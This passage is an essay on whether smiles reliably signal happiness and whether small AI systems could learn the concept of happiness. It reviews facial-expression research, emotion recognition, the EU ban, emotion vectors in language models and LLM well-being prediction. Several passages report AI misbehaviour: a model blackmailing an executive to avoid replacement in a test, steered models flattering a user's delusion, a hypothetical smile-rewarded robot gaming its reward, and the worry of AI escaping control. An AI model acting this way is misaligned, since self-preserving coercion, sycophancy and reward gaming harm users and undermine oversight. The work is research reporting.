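Athletes' behavior during the anthem is weaker evidence than bowlers' behavior that happiness doesn't naturally produce smiles. Athletes know that they should look solemn while the anthem plays, and psychologists who believe that happiness naturally produces smiles say that people learn to suppress them on such occasions. That explanation doesn't fit bowlers, because nobody expects them to look solemn while facing the pins. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares the human smile with the bared teeth by which other primates signal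 appeasement and friendliness, and says that people smile much more in company than when they enjoy something alone.

These studies mostly show how seldom happy people smile when they are not interacting with anyone. They provide less evidence about how many smiling people are unhappy. They also suggest that a smile detector's mistakes would not cancel out, because it would miss solitary happiness far more often than sociable happiness. More footage of the same kind would not help. A companion robot rewarded for each smile could learn to keep its owner talking, because people smile during conversation but hardly ever while enjoying a novel.

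### Smiles that involve the eyes

One reply is that these studies don't separate real smiles from polite ones. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne distinguished smiles that only raise the corners of the mouth from smiles that also contract the muscle around the eyes. This muscle lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. The psychologist Paul Ekman called the second kind Duchenne smiles and argued that they mark real enjoyment, because most people find the eye muscle hard to control at will. If he was right, engineers could exclude polite smiles like the receptionists' by training a recogniser only on Duchenne smiles.

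People can pose Duchenne smiles, which wrinkle the skin around the eyes. *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (Krumhuber and Manstead, 2009) compared people smiling at amusing material with people told to pose a smile, and found similar numbers of Duchenne smiles in both groups. A broad smile also pushes up the cheeks whatever its cause, so these wrinkles may partly indicate how strongly someone is smiling.

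The best-known dispute about happy people's faces is over photographs of judo fighters at the Athens Olympics. Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) reported Duchenne smiles on 29 of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match. Matsumoto later wrote that this work filled a glaring gap, because the evidence that emotions show on the face had come from laboratories. Crivelli and colleagues objected that the pictures were not a systematic record of the winners' expressions, because a sports photographer had taken them and Matsumoto and Willingham had analysed 190 out of 2,735.

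Crivelli and colleagues used video instead. Trained coders examined the first seven seconds after each of 55 victories at Spain's under-23 championships frame by frame and found Duchenne smiles in 8. In recordings of international competitions, 25 of 119 winners showed one within five seconds. Winners were much more likely to have their mouths open, possibly because they were exhausted. Of the 33 Duchenne smiles, 31 came from fighters gesturing to the audience.

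Crivelli and colleagues take this as support for the view that people smile to influence others, whatever they feel. Crivelli and Fridlund describe facial displays in general as tools for changing other people's behaviour. In the international sample, the odds of a Duchenne smile were about six times higher for winners who were gesturing to the audience. They were only 2.6 times higher for those who had won a medal match, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

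The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a fighter may wave to the crowd out of joy. The gesture would then be partly a measure of happiness, which would help explain why it predicts smiles better than the medal does. Crivelli and colleagues also asked 20 of the Spanish medallists to rate their happiness from 0 to 7. Those with Duchenne smiles averaged 6.3 and the others 5.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 20. The study is good evidence that very happy people often do not smile within a few seconds, but much weaker evidence that Duchenne smiles are unrelated to how happy people are.

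### The size of the link

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for calling a facial movement the expression of an emotion. The movement must appear in most cases of that emotion (reliability) and seldom without it (specificity). Both criteria must hold across different groups of people and situations, and there must be independent evidence that the person felt the emotion. For reliability and specificity, they treat rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They conclude that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that how people express happiness varies substantially between cultures, situations and individuals. They also conclude that one facial configuration can express several emotions or none.

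They also found that researchers almost never address the last requirement. No pattern of heartbeat, sweating or brain activity reliably identifies a particular emotion, so researchers usually compare faces with what people say they feel. Self-reports have problems too, but there is no obviously better standard for happiness.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combines results from many experiments on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average effect size for an emotion and its predicted expression occurring together was 0.13 when only complete expressions counted, and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Durán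 and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They estimated that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left two kinds of studies out of the main analysis of happiness: studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different times. They said that including these studies would have made the link stronger.

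Both sides can be right, because they apply different standards. An association can be large for social psychology and still be a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose the correlation for happiness were 0.30 and both quantities followed bell-shaped distributions. If an engineer picked two people at random, the one with the stronger smile would be the happier of the two about 60% of the time, and a coin would manage 50%. (The real figure for happiness may be higher or lower, since 0.30 is an average over all six emotions.)

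Hibbard's machine would watch each person for years, so some of these errors would average out. If how much a man smiles varies randomly around how he feels, a thousand observations will be much more informative than one. But more observations will not correct for his temperament or his job. A receptionist who smiles for eight hours a day will look happier than a night-shift cleaner in every month of the record. Hibbard's 2005 version aims at satisfaction with life as a whole, and it would also need evidence linking smiles to that, because the field studies compare smiles with how people felt over seconds or minutes.

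### Faces around the world

Happiness may be one of the easier emotions to read. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, psychologists analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Other people had rated the scenarios for 13 kinds of emotion. Only happiness, fear and surprise had facial configurations that were even moderately reliable and specific. The photographs show how actors portray happiness, which may differ from how happy people look. People also rated the emotion in the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

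The largest study supporting the view that cultures share facial expressions is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of expression and applied it to 6 million videos from 144 countries. They checked which expressions appeared more often in which contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sports, and found that about 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. If each culture had invented its own use for the smile, the patterns would have differed much more. But they compared faces with events, as Kraut and Johnston did, and had no reports from the people in the videos, so they could not tell whether a wedding guest smiled because she was delighted or because guests are supposed to smile.

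Cowen and other colleagues later collected such reports for *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024). People in North America, Europe and Japan watched short videos and described their feelings while a camera recorded their faces. In 45,231 of these recordings, the researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that help to distinguish one reported experience from another. Many movements were stronger or weaker in Japan than elsewhere but went with similar feelings. This study is the best evidence here for Hibbard because it connects faces to what people said they felt, on a large scale and without restricting them to six emotions. But it also found very large differences between individuals, even when they watched the same video.

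Studies of small, isolated societies give a less favourable picture. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in faces, and suggested that people learn these meanings from their culture. In such research, people have often matched smiles with happiness, while doing much worse on expressions of fear or disgust. For Hibbard, a smile that most of humanity understands would be useful even if people had to learn its meaning. But a machine would learn from it what people take a smile to mean, which may differ from what the person smiling feels. The receptionist relies on that shared meaning when she smiles at a guest she dislikes.

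### Adding voices and bodies

Hibbard's plan also included voices and body language, and there is good evidence that bodies convey information that faces lack. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People could tell winners from losers when they saw only the bodies, but not when they saw only the faces. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) argues that people express emotion with coordinated movements of the whole body, and that research has focused too much on fixed facial poses.

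Software also recognizes emotions better when it can use several signals. D'Mello and Kory (2015) reviewed 90 systems that combined sources such as face, voice and posture, and found that 85% were more accurate than their best single source alone. The average improvement was about 10%, but it was nearly 13% for acted emotions and less than 5% for natural ones. An actor told to be happy makes every signal match, from the grin to the tone of voice, while in ordinary life someone may laugh with tense shoulders or sit still and be content.

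A second signal also helps less if it tends to be wrong for the same reasons as the first. In the hotel example, 160 happy smiles and 320 polite ones left a 33% chance that a smiling receptionist was happy. Suppose her voice is cheerful in 80% of her happy moments and 40% of the others, whether or not she is smiling. Then 128 of the happy smiles and 128 of the polite ones come with a cheerful voice, so the chance that she is happy when she smiles and sounds cheerful is 50%. But if a cheerful voice accompanies every smile as part of her professional manner, the chance stays at 33%.

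Context could help a machine judge more accurately whether a smile shows happiness. If a woman is at work, a guest has been rude to her, and she stops smiling when he leaves, there is good reason to doubt that her smile showed happiness. This favours Hibbard's later idea of a machine with a detailed model of people's lives over the simple recogniser he wanted to build first.

### What recognition software is scored against

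Commercial software has labelled faces as happy for years, but its reported accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. Some programs only identify movements, such as raised lip corners. Barrett and colleagues report that the best of these agreed with trained human coders about 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front, even when the photographs came from a different collection. In a 2017 competition on more natural images, accuracy fell below 83%, and entrants scored below 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed movements and false alarms. Software has improved since then, but even perfect agreement would mean only that the program identified the same movements as the coders.

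Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can now name the expression on a posed face about as well as people can. Nelson, Winbush and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on a standard set of photographs in which actors pose different emotions, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 matched or exceeded human performance overall. The correct answer was the expression the actor had tried to produce, whether or not the actor felt the emotion. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model can tell whether a smiling receptionist is happy or just being polite.

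Systems that combine video and sound often use human labels as their standard too. In *R1-Omni*, Zhao, Wei and Bo (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to name the emotion in short clips, many of them from films, rewarding it when its answer matched the human annotators' label. This improved its results, including on recordings of actors that were unlike its training clips. This training method also rewards the model for learning "looks happy to a labeller", the concept that Habryka warned about.

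Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, used the stricter standard of what people said they felt. They point out that developers of several recognition tools have taken the link between feelings and faces for granted. Using 232 videos of people reacting spontaneously to tasks designed to evoke emotions, they compared each person's report with the judgements of more than a thousand observers and of a commercial program, Affdex. The observers and the program were both poor at identifying the reported feelings.

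Self-reports can still be used as training data. Cowen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can learn something about reported feelings from faces, and an engineer could give Hibbard's recogniser the same kind of labels. She would have to interrupt people to ask how they felt, which costs more than paying someone to look at photographs. She would also be training the machine to predict what people say about their happiness, which is still a proxy, though a closer one than a smile.

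### The European ban

*Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), an Association for Psychological Science press release about the review by Barrett and colleagues, mentioned companies experimenting with software to track job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and colleagues said such software might detect facial movements but did not detect their psychological meaning.

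The European Union later made a similar distinction in law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems. The main shortcomings they list are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues identified. The recitals also mention the imbalance of power at work and in education, so more accurate software would not remove every reason for the ban.

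According to another recital, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Under this ban, a hotel may use a camera to detect when its receptionist smiles, but may not use AI to infer from her smile that she is happy.

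## What language models, small and large, have learned about happiness

A camera at a hotel desk can record a receptionist's smile but not the reason for it. Language models learn from written accounts of people's lives, which often include such reasons, so they provide a different test of Habryka's claim about low-powered systems. If he was right, small language models should have at best a badly distorted concept of happiness.

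### What counts as low-powered now

In 2022, Habryka used the example of GPT-3, which he said gave incoherent answers to questions about happiness. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable settings and was one of the largest language models in 2020. Models with a small fraction of that number now beat it on many standard tests, partly because their developers trained them on much more text. Ability is what matters for Hibbard's plan, and size is a poor guide to it. A model that runs on a phone is clearly still low-powered. The largest current models are harder to place, because they outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others.

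Later models were no longer incoherent about everyday feelings. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of happiness, fear, anger and other emotional qualities with human participants' ratings of the same material. The correlation was 0.970 for "happy" but only 0.671 for surprise. GPT-4 is a large model, so these results are little evidence about low-powered systems.

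Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small models from Alibaba with roughly half a billion and three billion settings. GPT-3 is about 350 times the size of the smaller one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) looked for emotions in the two models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes a text. Khan and colleagues took texts that people had labelled with one of eight emotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant, and compared the activity for each emotion with the average for the other seven. This gave them eight directions, each a particular pattern of change in those numbers.

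They then reduced each tweet in another collection to eight scores, one for each direction, and trained a simple classifier to tell positive tweets from negative ones using only those scores. Its accuracy was about 88.7% with the smaller model and 90.7% with the larger. Even the smaller model's activity therefore contains a good deal of information about whether a tweet is positive.

The models may not depend much on these directions, though. When Khan and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of the models' own judgements of tweets fell only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions that affected the models' activity about as much. The extra loss was even smaller on sentences from film reviews and could have been due to chance. A model may represent the same information in several places, so that removing one copy makes little difference.

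Five years before Habryka made his claim, some much weaker systems could already tell pleasant writing from unpleasant. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes a 2017 network that learned only to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character, but developed a single unit that tracked whether the text was positive or negative.

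But sorting tweets is far easier than recognising happiness. A woman may post a positive tweet thanking the nurses on her ward during the worst week of her life. The small models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which Hibbard's recogniser would not have had. The results are evidence against a general claim that weak systems cannot learn anything like the concept, but they don't show what a weak system would learn from photographs of smiling people.

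### Predicting viewers' feelings from video

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) came closer to Hibbard's first step in the same year Habryka made his claim. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, they trained models to predict how short, silent videos make people feel. They paid online workers to watch 61,046 clips, most around 14 seconds long, and choose which of 27 emotions they had felt most strongly. About 13 workers rated each clip. The best model's first guess was among the three strongest emotions for a clip 68.9% of the time. Always answering "amusement" would have scored 35.7%, and guessing at random 11.1%.

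For a second set of 26,670 clips, workers compared two clips at a time and marked which was more pleasant. The model gave each clip a score, and training adjusted the scores to predict the workers' choices with this formula:

P(first clip more pleasant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two clips. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first is higher by 2. Language model developers commonly train reward models in much the same way, using people's choices between two answers. The best video model chose the more pleasant clip 86.7% of the time. It put whole lists of three or four clips in the right order 44.6% of the time, against about 17% by chance.

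Most of this ability depended on what the model had learned beforehand. A model that had learned to recognise human actions, such as dancing or playing an instrument, reached 86.7%, while the same design without that training reached only 63.4%. This fits Wentworth's suggestion that a modest number of labels can pick out a human concept once a system has learned a lot about the world. It also suggests that Hibbard's simple machine would have done better if it had learned about human activities before it was taught about happiness.

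The scores partly reflect how Mazeika and colleagues chose their examples. They kept a comparison only if at least eight of nine workers agreed, which removed the cases where pleasantness is hardest to judge. Workers also reported their own feelings, not those of the people in the clips, which Hibbard's recogniser would need to identify. Viewers may enjoy a video of a man slipping on ice even if the fall hurt him, so a machine that maximised viewers' enjoyment might cause more such falls.

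Mazeika and colleagues also used the emotions that workers had reported to predict which of two clips was more pleasant. They were right 51% of the time using "joy" alone, barely better than chance, and 89.6% of the time using all 27 emotions. They had deliberately included pairs that evoked similar emotions, which made joy less useful than it would be for clips that evoked very different ones. Even so, a machine that learned only to detect joy would have missed most of what made one of these clips more pleasant than another.

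### How researchers find an emotion vector

A language model's answers to questions about happiness may reproduce common phrases, but researchers can also look for the concept inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in total.

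They next ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each story they averaged the activity from the 50th token onwards, a token being a word or part of a word, because by then the emotion should be apparent. The emotion vector for "happy" is the average over the happy stories minus the average across all the emotions:

v(happy) = mean activity for happy stories − mean activity across all 171 emotions

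Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging 3 and 5 in happy stories but 1 and 5 across stories of all emotions. The vector would be (2, 0). The subtraction removes the second number because it is equally high across all the emotions, perhaps because it marks the text as fiction. The first remains because it is higher than usual in happy stories. A real model's activity has thousands of numbers, and some unwanted patterns survive the subtraction. To reduce them, Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations.

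A researcher can then run any other text through the model and measure how strongly the model's activity points in the direction of the "happy" vector.

### Checking that the vectors follow meaning

A vector that detected only the word "happy" and its synonyms would be of little use to Hibbard. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for this with 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. The "happy" vector responded to a message in which a parent reports a daughter's first steps, and the "desperate" vector responded to one in which someone who has been out of work for 18 months receives an eviction notice. Most of the other messages also produced the expected match.

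In a stricter test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single number in a message. The user said they felt really great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asked for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The user was cheerful in both versions, but the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. The difference appeared mainly in the model's later layers, after it had combined the number with the rest of the message.

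Another pair of messages describes the same anniversary party, with live music and close friends, but the couple's marriage has been good lately in one version and hard in the other. The "happy" vector was considerably more active before the model's reply to the couple who were doing well. A smile detector at the party would have had much less information for telling the two cases apart. The later layers also handled negation correctly, so the vector for an emotion was active when someone reported feeling it and close to zero when they denied it.

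In another model, Hollowell found further evidence against simple word matching. For each of 171 emotion vectors, he searched a large collection of ordinary documents for the passages that activated it most strongly. Of these documents, 148 contained the emotion's name, but activity peaked on that word in only nine. The peaks were often in odd places, such as on a number standing in for someone's name. The vectors identified emotional passages reliably but were poor at identifying which word carried the emotion.

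The Tylenol result also shows why an emotion vector can't simply be used to measure a person's happiness. The user feels wonderful, but the "terrified" vector reflects the danger. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, these vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, not one person's feelings over time. That emotion may belong to the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

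Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find such a record. They had a model write dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from the model's activity. The classifier identified hidden emotions correctly 76.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. An engineer would want this ability for the polite receptionist. But when the researchers applied the classifier to ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues, which is the same kind of failure as the tank detector's in Yudkowsky's story.

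### Changing a vector to change behaviour

A vector could track pleasant situations without influencing what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for influence using steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activity while it runs. They first asked the model to choose between every pair from a list of 64 activities, including formatting data and helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against one another. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

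The researchers then added a vector while the model processed the descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if two activities had been level, the model would choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the ones that best predicted the model's original choices also tended to change them most. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices.

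But adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. When one user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but it encouraged the belief when the "loving" vector was added. Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher.

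In a test where an AI assistant could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive over an affair, an early version of the model did so in 22% of trials. Adding the pattern for "desperate" raised this to 72%, but adding the pattern for either "happy" or "sad" lowered it, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that they do not show that the model feels anything.

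These experiments show that a concept of happiness can influence how an assistant behaves. But no one asked the model to use the concept to compare plans by how happy they would make people, and that omission matters for Hibbard's plan. The steered model acted more like a happy or loving person, which is different from trying to make others happy.

### The same pattern in smaller models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the most capable models when Anthropic released it in 2025, so results from it alone would show little about weak systems. Researchers have since looked for the same structure in smaller models, mainly by comparing valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotional state is. They find the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most, and check whether each emotion's position along it matches people's ratings of pleasantness. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, positions along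 this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings across the 45 emotions that an earlier survey had also covered.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis with Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two much smaller models that anyone can download. The highest correlations they found were 0.76 and 0.83. Hollowell studied Gemma 2 27B, a somewhat larger model from Google, in the form it had before any training as an assistant, and found 0.72.

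| Model | Correlation with human valence | Stories | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 205,200 | about two-thirds of the way through |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | two sets of 1,539 | the best of 31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | two sets of 1,539 | the best of 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 205,200 | two-thirds of the way through |

The 0.83 doesn't mean that Gemma-4-E4B has a better concept of pleasantness than Claude, because van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion where Anthropic had used 1,200, and a different set of human ratings. They also reported the layer and set of stories that gave the highest figure, which favours their models. The layer matters a great deal. With one set of stories, Gemma-4-E4B's correlation peaked fairly early and fell almost to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions had hardly changed. Someone who tested only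 the later layers might have concluded that the model had no axis for pleasantness.

Hollowell's comparison is closer to the original. He generated new stories with the same model and design, and chose the layer before looking at the results. His lower figure may be partly due to chance, since its uncertainty range includes 0.81. The result also shows that a model can learn this structure from predicting text, without any training to be pleasant to users.

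Part of the axis is present before the model does much processing. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. Using these lists alone, before the model had combined any words, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so these lists account for about 23% of the variation in the ratings and the later layer for about 52%. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated their own result, which did not surprise them, as a check that their vectors made sense.

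A second axis, roughly how intense an emotion is, was much less consistent. In Claude, its correlation with human ratings was 0.66. Van der Ben and colleagues found at most 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus, but up to 0.45 with stories by Gemma. The training stories may therefore affect fine distinctions among pleasant states, such as between excitement and contentment, more than the basic distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

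These correlations show that fairly small models arrange emotion words by pleasantness much as people do, which Habryka's claim gave little reason to expect. But a model could put "joyful", "contented" and "miserable" in the right order without consistently classifying the cheerful wife whose husband has gambled away their savings as happy or unhappy. The stories are also fiction written by language models, and may portray emotions more obviously than people show them in life. Neither group tested whether steering along these axes changes the smaller models' behavior.

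### Predicting how satisfied people are with their lives

By 2005 Hibbard wanted machines to aim at life satisfaction, which involves much more than the mood of a paragraph. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested whether language models could predict it. They used World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people, 1,000 in each of 64 countries. They gave each model a short description of a person, including age, country, income, health, employment and how free the person felt, and asked it to predict that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

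On average, the predictions of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were 1.57 points away from the person's own answer. Gemma 3 27B had the largest error, 1.80 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between. Linear regression, which adds up a fixed number of points for each fact about a person, was off by 1.37. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the difference between Gemma and the regression, about 0.4 points, to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

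The regression had a large advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey answers and tested it on the rest, while the language models had to rely on what they had already learned. The result shows that the models' general knowledge predicted the answers less well than a formula fitted to the same survey. It leaves open whether the models could have learned from the survey too. It also shows how little income, health and marital status reveal about one person's life satisfaction. Even a close friend who understood life satisfaction perfectly might struggle to guess someone's score from those facts.

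The models gave too little weight to how free people felt and to differences in income, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All except Claude also greatly overestimated the benefit of education. In the survey, education adds little to satisfaction once income, work and marriage are taken into account, but people often write about it as a mark of success. The models may have learned how people write about a good life better than what goes with being satisfied.

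The models' predictions also varied too little between countries. Adjusted for people's circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. The models did not predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico and Colombia, or the low satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, whose people probably wrote less of the models' training text.

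All the methods, especially the language models, did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below. This would be a serious flaw in Hibbard's machine, which was supposed to help the least happy first. If it overestimated how satisfied they were, it would help other people first.

Correcting a mistake like this is difficult because the correction can also change other predictions. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people in most other regions, its predictions for sub-Saharan Africa improved, though they were still too high. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed. Engineers who correct a concept in one place would have to check whether it has changed elsewhere.

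These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Newer models may have closed some of the gap, so the figures don't establish a limit on language models in general.

### Cases that no one has described before

Valence axes and survey predictions both concern ordinary emotions and lives, but Yudkowsky's objection was about situations unlike anything in the training data. Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closer to testing such situations in one experiment, which used facts they made up.

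The researchers gave each model fake research papers about, for example, hearing unicorn voices every day and having a dinosaur companion. The papers claimed that people who heard the unicorns were more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The researchers then added one of seven statements to realistic descriptions of people. Two of the statements came from the papers. The other five changed gradually in wording from one to the other, and included hearing whispers from fairy friends, befriending creatures that speak riddles, and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The models had no information about how any of these five affects people.

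The scores GPT-4o mini and Gemma predicted rose smoothly along the path as the wording became more like the unicorn statement. Llama's changed less steadily. Claude's moved slightly in the same direction, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The trend reversed when the researchers swapped the claims, making the dinosaur good and the unicorns bad. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no such trend.

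Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that the models relied on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. The experiment does not establish this, because nobody knows the right answer. A person who believed that unicorn voices make people more satisfied might reasonably expect fairy whispers to help too. The experiment does show that some models readily extend a claim to new cases that sound similar, which would be dangerous if a case sounded like happiness but lacked what people value about it. It does not show how often the models would make that mistake, or that Claude's caution comes from better understanding.

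Other tests used cases much closer to familiar ones. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to correct the small Qwen models' judgements of tweets or film reviews, then applied them unchanged to 20,000 product reviews. The classifiers made the models more accurate, but those that used the emotion scores did not consistently beat a simpler correction based on how strongly the model had favoured "positive" over "negative". Product reviews were new to these classifiers, but they are not unusual cases for the concept of happiness. The misleading story about a plucked chicken was more unusual, but it was a single prompt and had nothing to do with happiness.

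A direct test would use new descriptions of people who show some of the usual signs of happiness but lack others. One person might be on a permanent, harmless drug high, another cheerful only because of a lie, and a third content after a machine had altered her to want very little. Researchers would collect people's judgements of each life, keep them out of the models' training data, and compare them with the answers of small and large models. Some of these judgements could come from psychologists' experiments on how people use the word "happy".

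If a very small model's answers matched people's in most of these cases, that would be strong evidence against Habryka's claim. If only the largest models' answers did, he would have been right about small systems, and Hibbard's simple machine would be the wrong place to start. Where people disagreed, there would be no single correct answer, so researchers could compare the model's predictions with the whole spread of human answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the emotions of people watching the same video.

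## Whether people have a coherent concept of happiness

People's concept of happiness may not be good enough to pass on to a machine, even if a small machine can learn it. Habryka gave this as one reason for rejecting Hibbard's plan, saying that people have no coherent model of happiness and that he had no robust concept of it himself. A machine that learned only what people could teach it would learn the same incoherent concept. A deep understanding of happiness would therefore take much more than human ability, and Habryka thought that a machine with that much ability might well escape human control before it got there.

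The argument draws a conclusion about machines from the claim that people's concept of happiness is incoherent. "Incoherent" could mean several things, and whether the argument works depends on which of them is true of the concept.

The claim that people have no coherent concept of happiness could mean that they have no explicit definition of it. That is true, but it doesn't support Habryka's argument, because the lack of a definition is why Hibbard proposed teaching by example.

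The claim that people lack a coherent concept of happiness could mean that they disagree with one another. One labeller might apply the word "happy" only to cheerful people, and another only to people who are proud of their lives. Their labels would conflict, but each labeller could be consistent, and a machine of modest ability could learn both patterns.

People's concept of happiness could also be incoherent because one person's judgements conflict. A woman might rate every day of a holiday as miserable at the time and later call it one of the happiest weeks of her year. A machine that copied both judgements would have the same inconsistency.

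Finally, it could mean that people have no answer for unfamiliar cases, such as the person on a permanent, harmless drug high, in which case a machine has no human judgement to copy.

Habryka's argument depends on there being conflicts within one person's judgements or cases without an answer, because otherwise a machine that copied people perfectly would have a usable concept. The argument also assumes that a better answer exists for a more intelligent mind to find. If people's judgements conflict and nothing determines which is right, superhuman ability will not help.

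### Pleasure, satisfaction and emotional condition

Some apparent conflicts come from using "happiness" to mean two things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), the philosopher Dan Haybron separates happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. His example is Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. Someone who finds this out can decide that Ned is not doing well without deciding that he was unhappy all along. The cheerful wife whose husband has gambled away their savings is a similar case.

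Most people seem to distinguish happiness from well-being when a question prompts them to. The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an experiment in which Haybron told people about a man who wrongly believed his life was going well. They said the man was happy but lacked well-being. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), Kneer and Haybron tested several terms, including "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that people's use of all of them depended far more on a person's psychological state than on external conditions. External conditions such as an undiscovered betrayal did affect whether people said someone was doing well, but usually not whether they called him happy.

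Even philosophers who use "happiness" to mean only a state of mind disagree about what that state is. Hedonists identify happiness with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Haybron's encyclopedia entry describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her moments are pleasant, apart from tearful breakdowns when things go quiet. A hedonist may have to call her happy. Haybron argues in *Happiness and pleasure* (2001) that happiness is partly a disposition to feel and react in certain ways, which no sum of passing experiences can capture.

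Fred Feldman defends a different kind of hedonism in *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* (2010). For him, the pleasure that matters is the attitude of being pleased about something, which need not involve any pleasant sensation. He imagines Dolores, who has long been in severe pain and receives a drug that reduces it. She still feels more bodily pain than pleasure, but she is delighted by the improvement, and Feldman's theory can count her as happy. Haybron's distressed woman is a harder case for the theory, because she may be pleased about many of the things that keep her busy.

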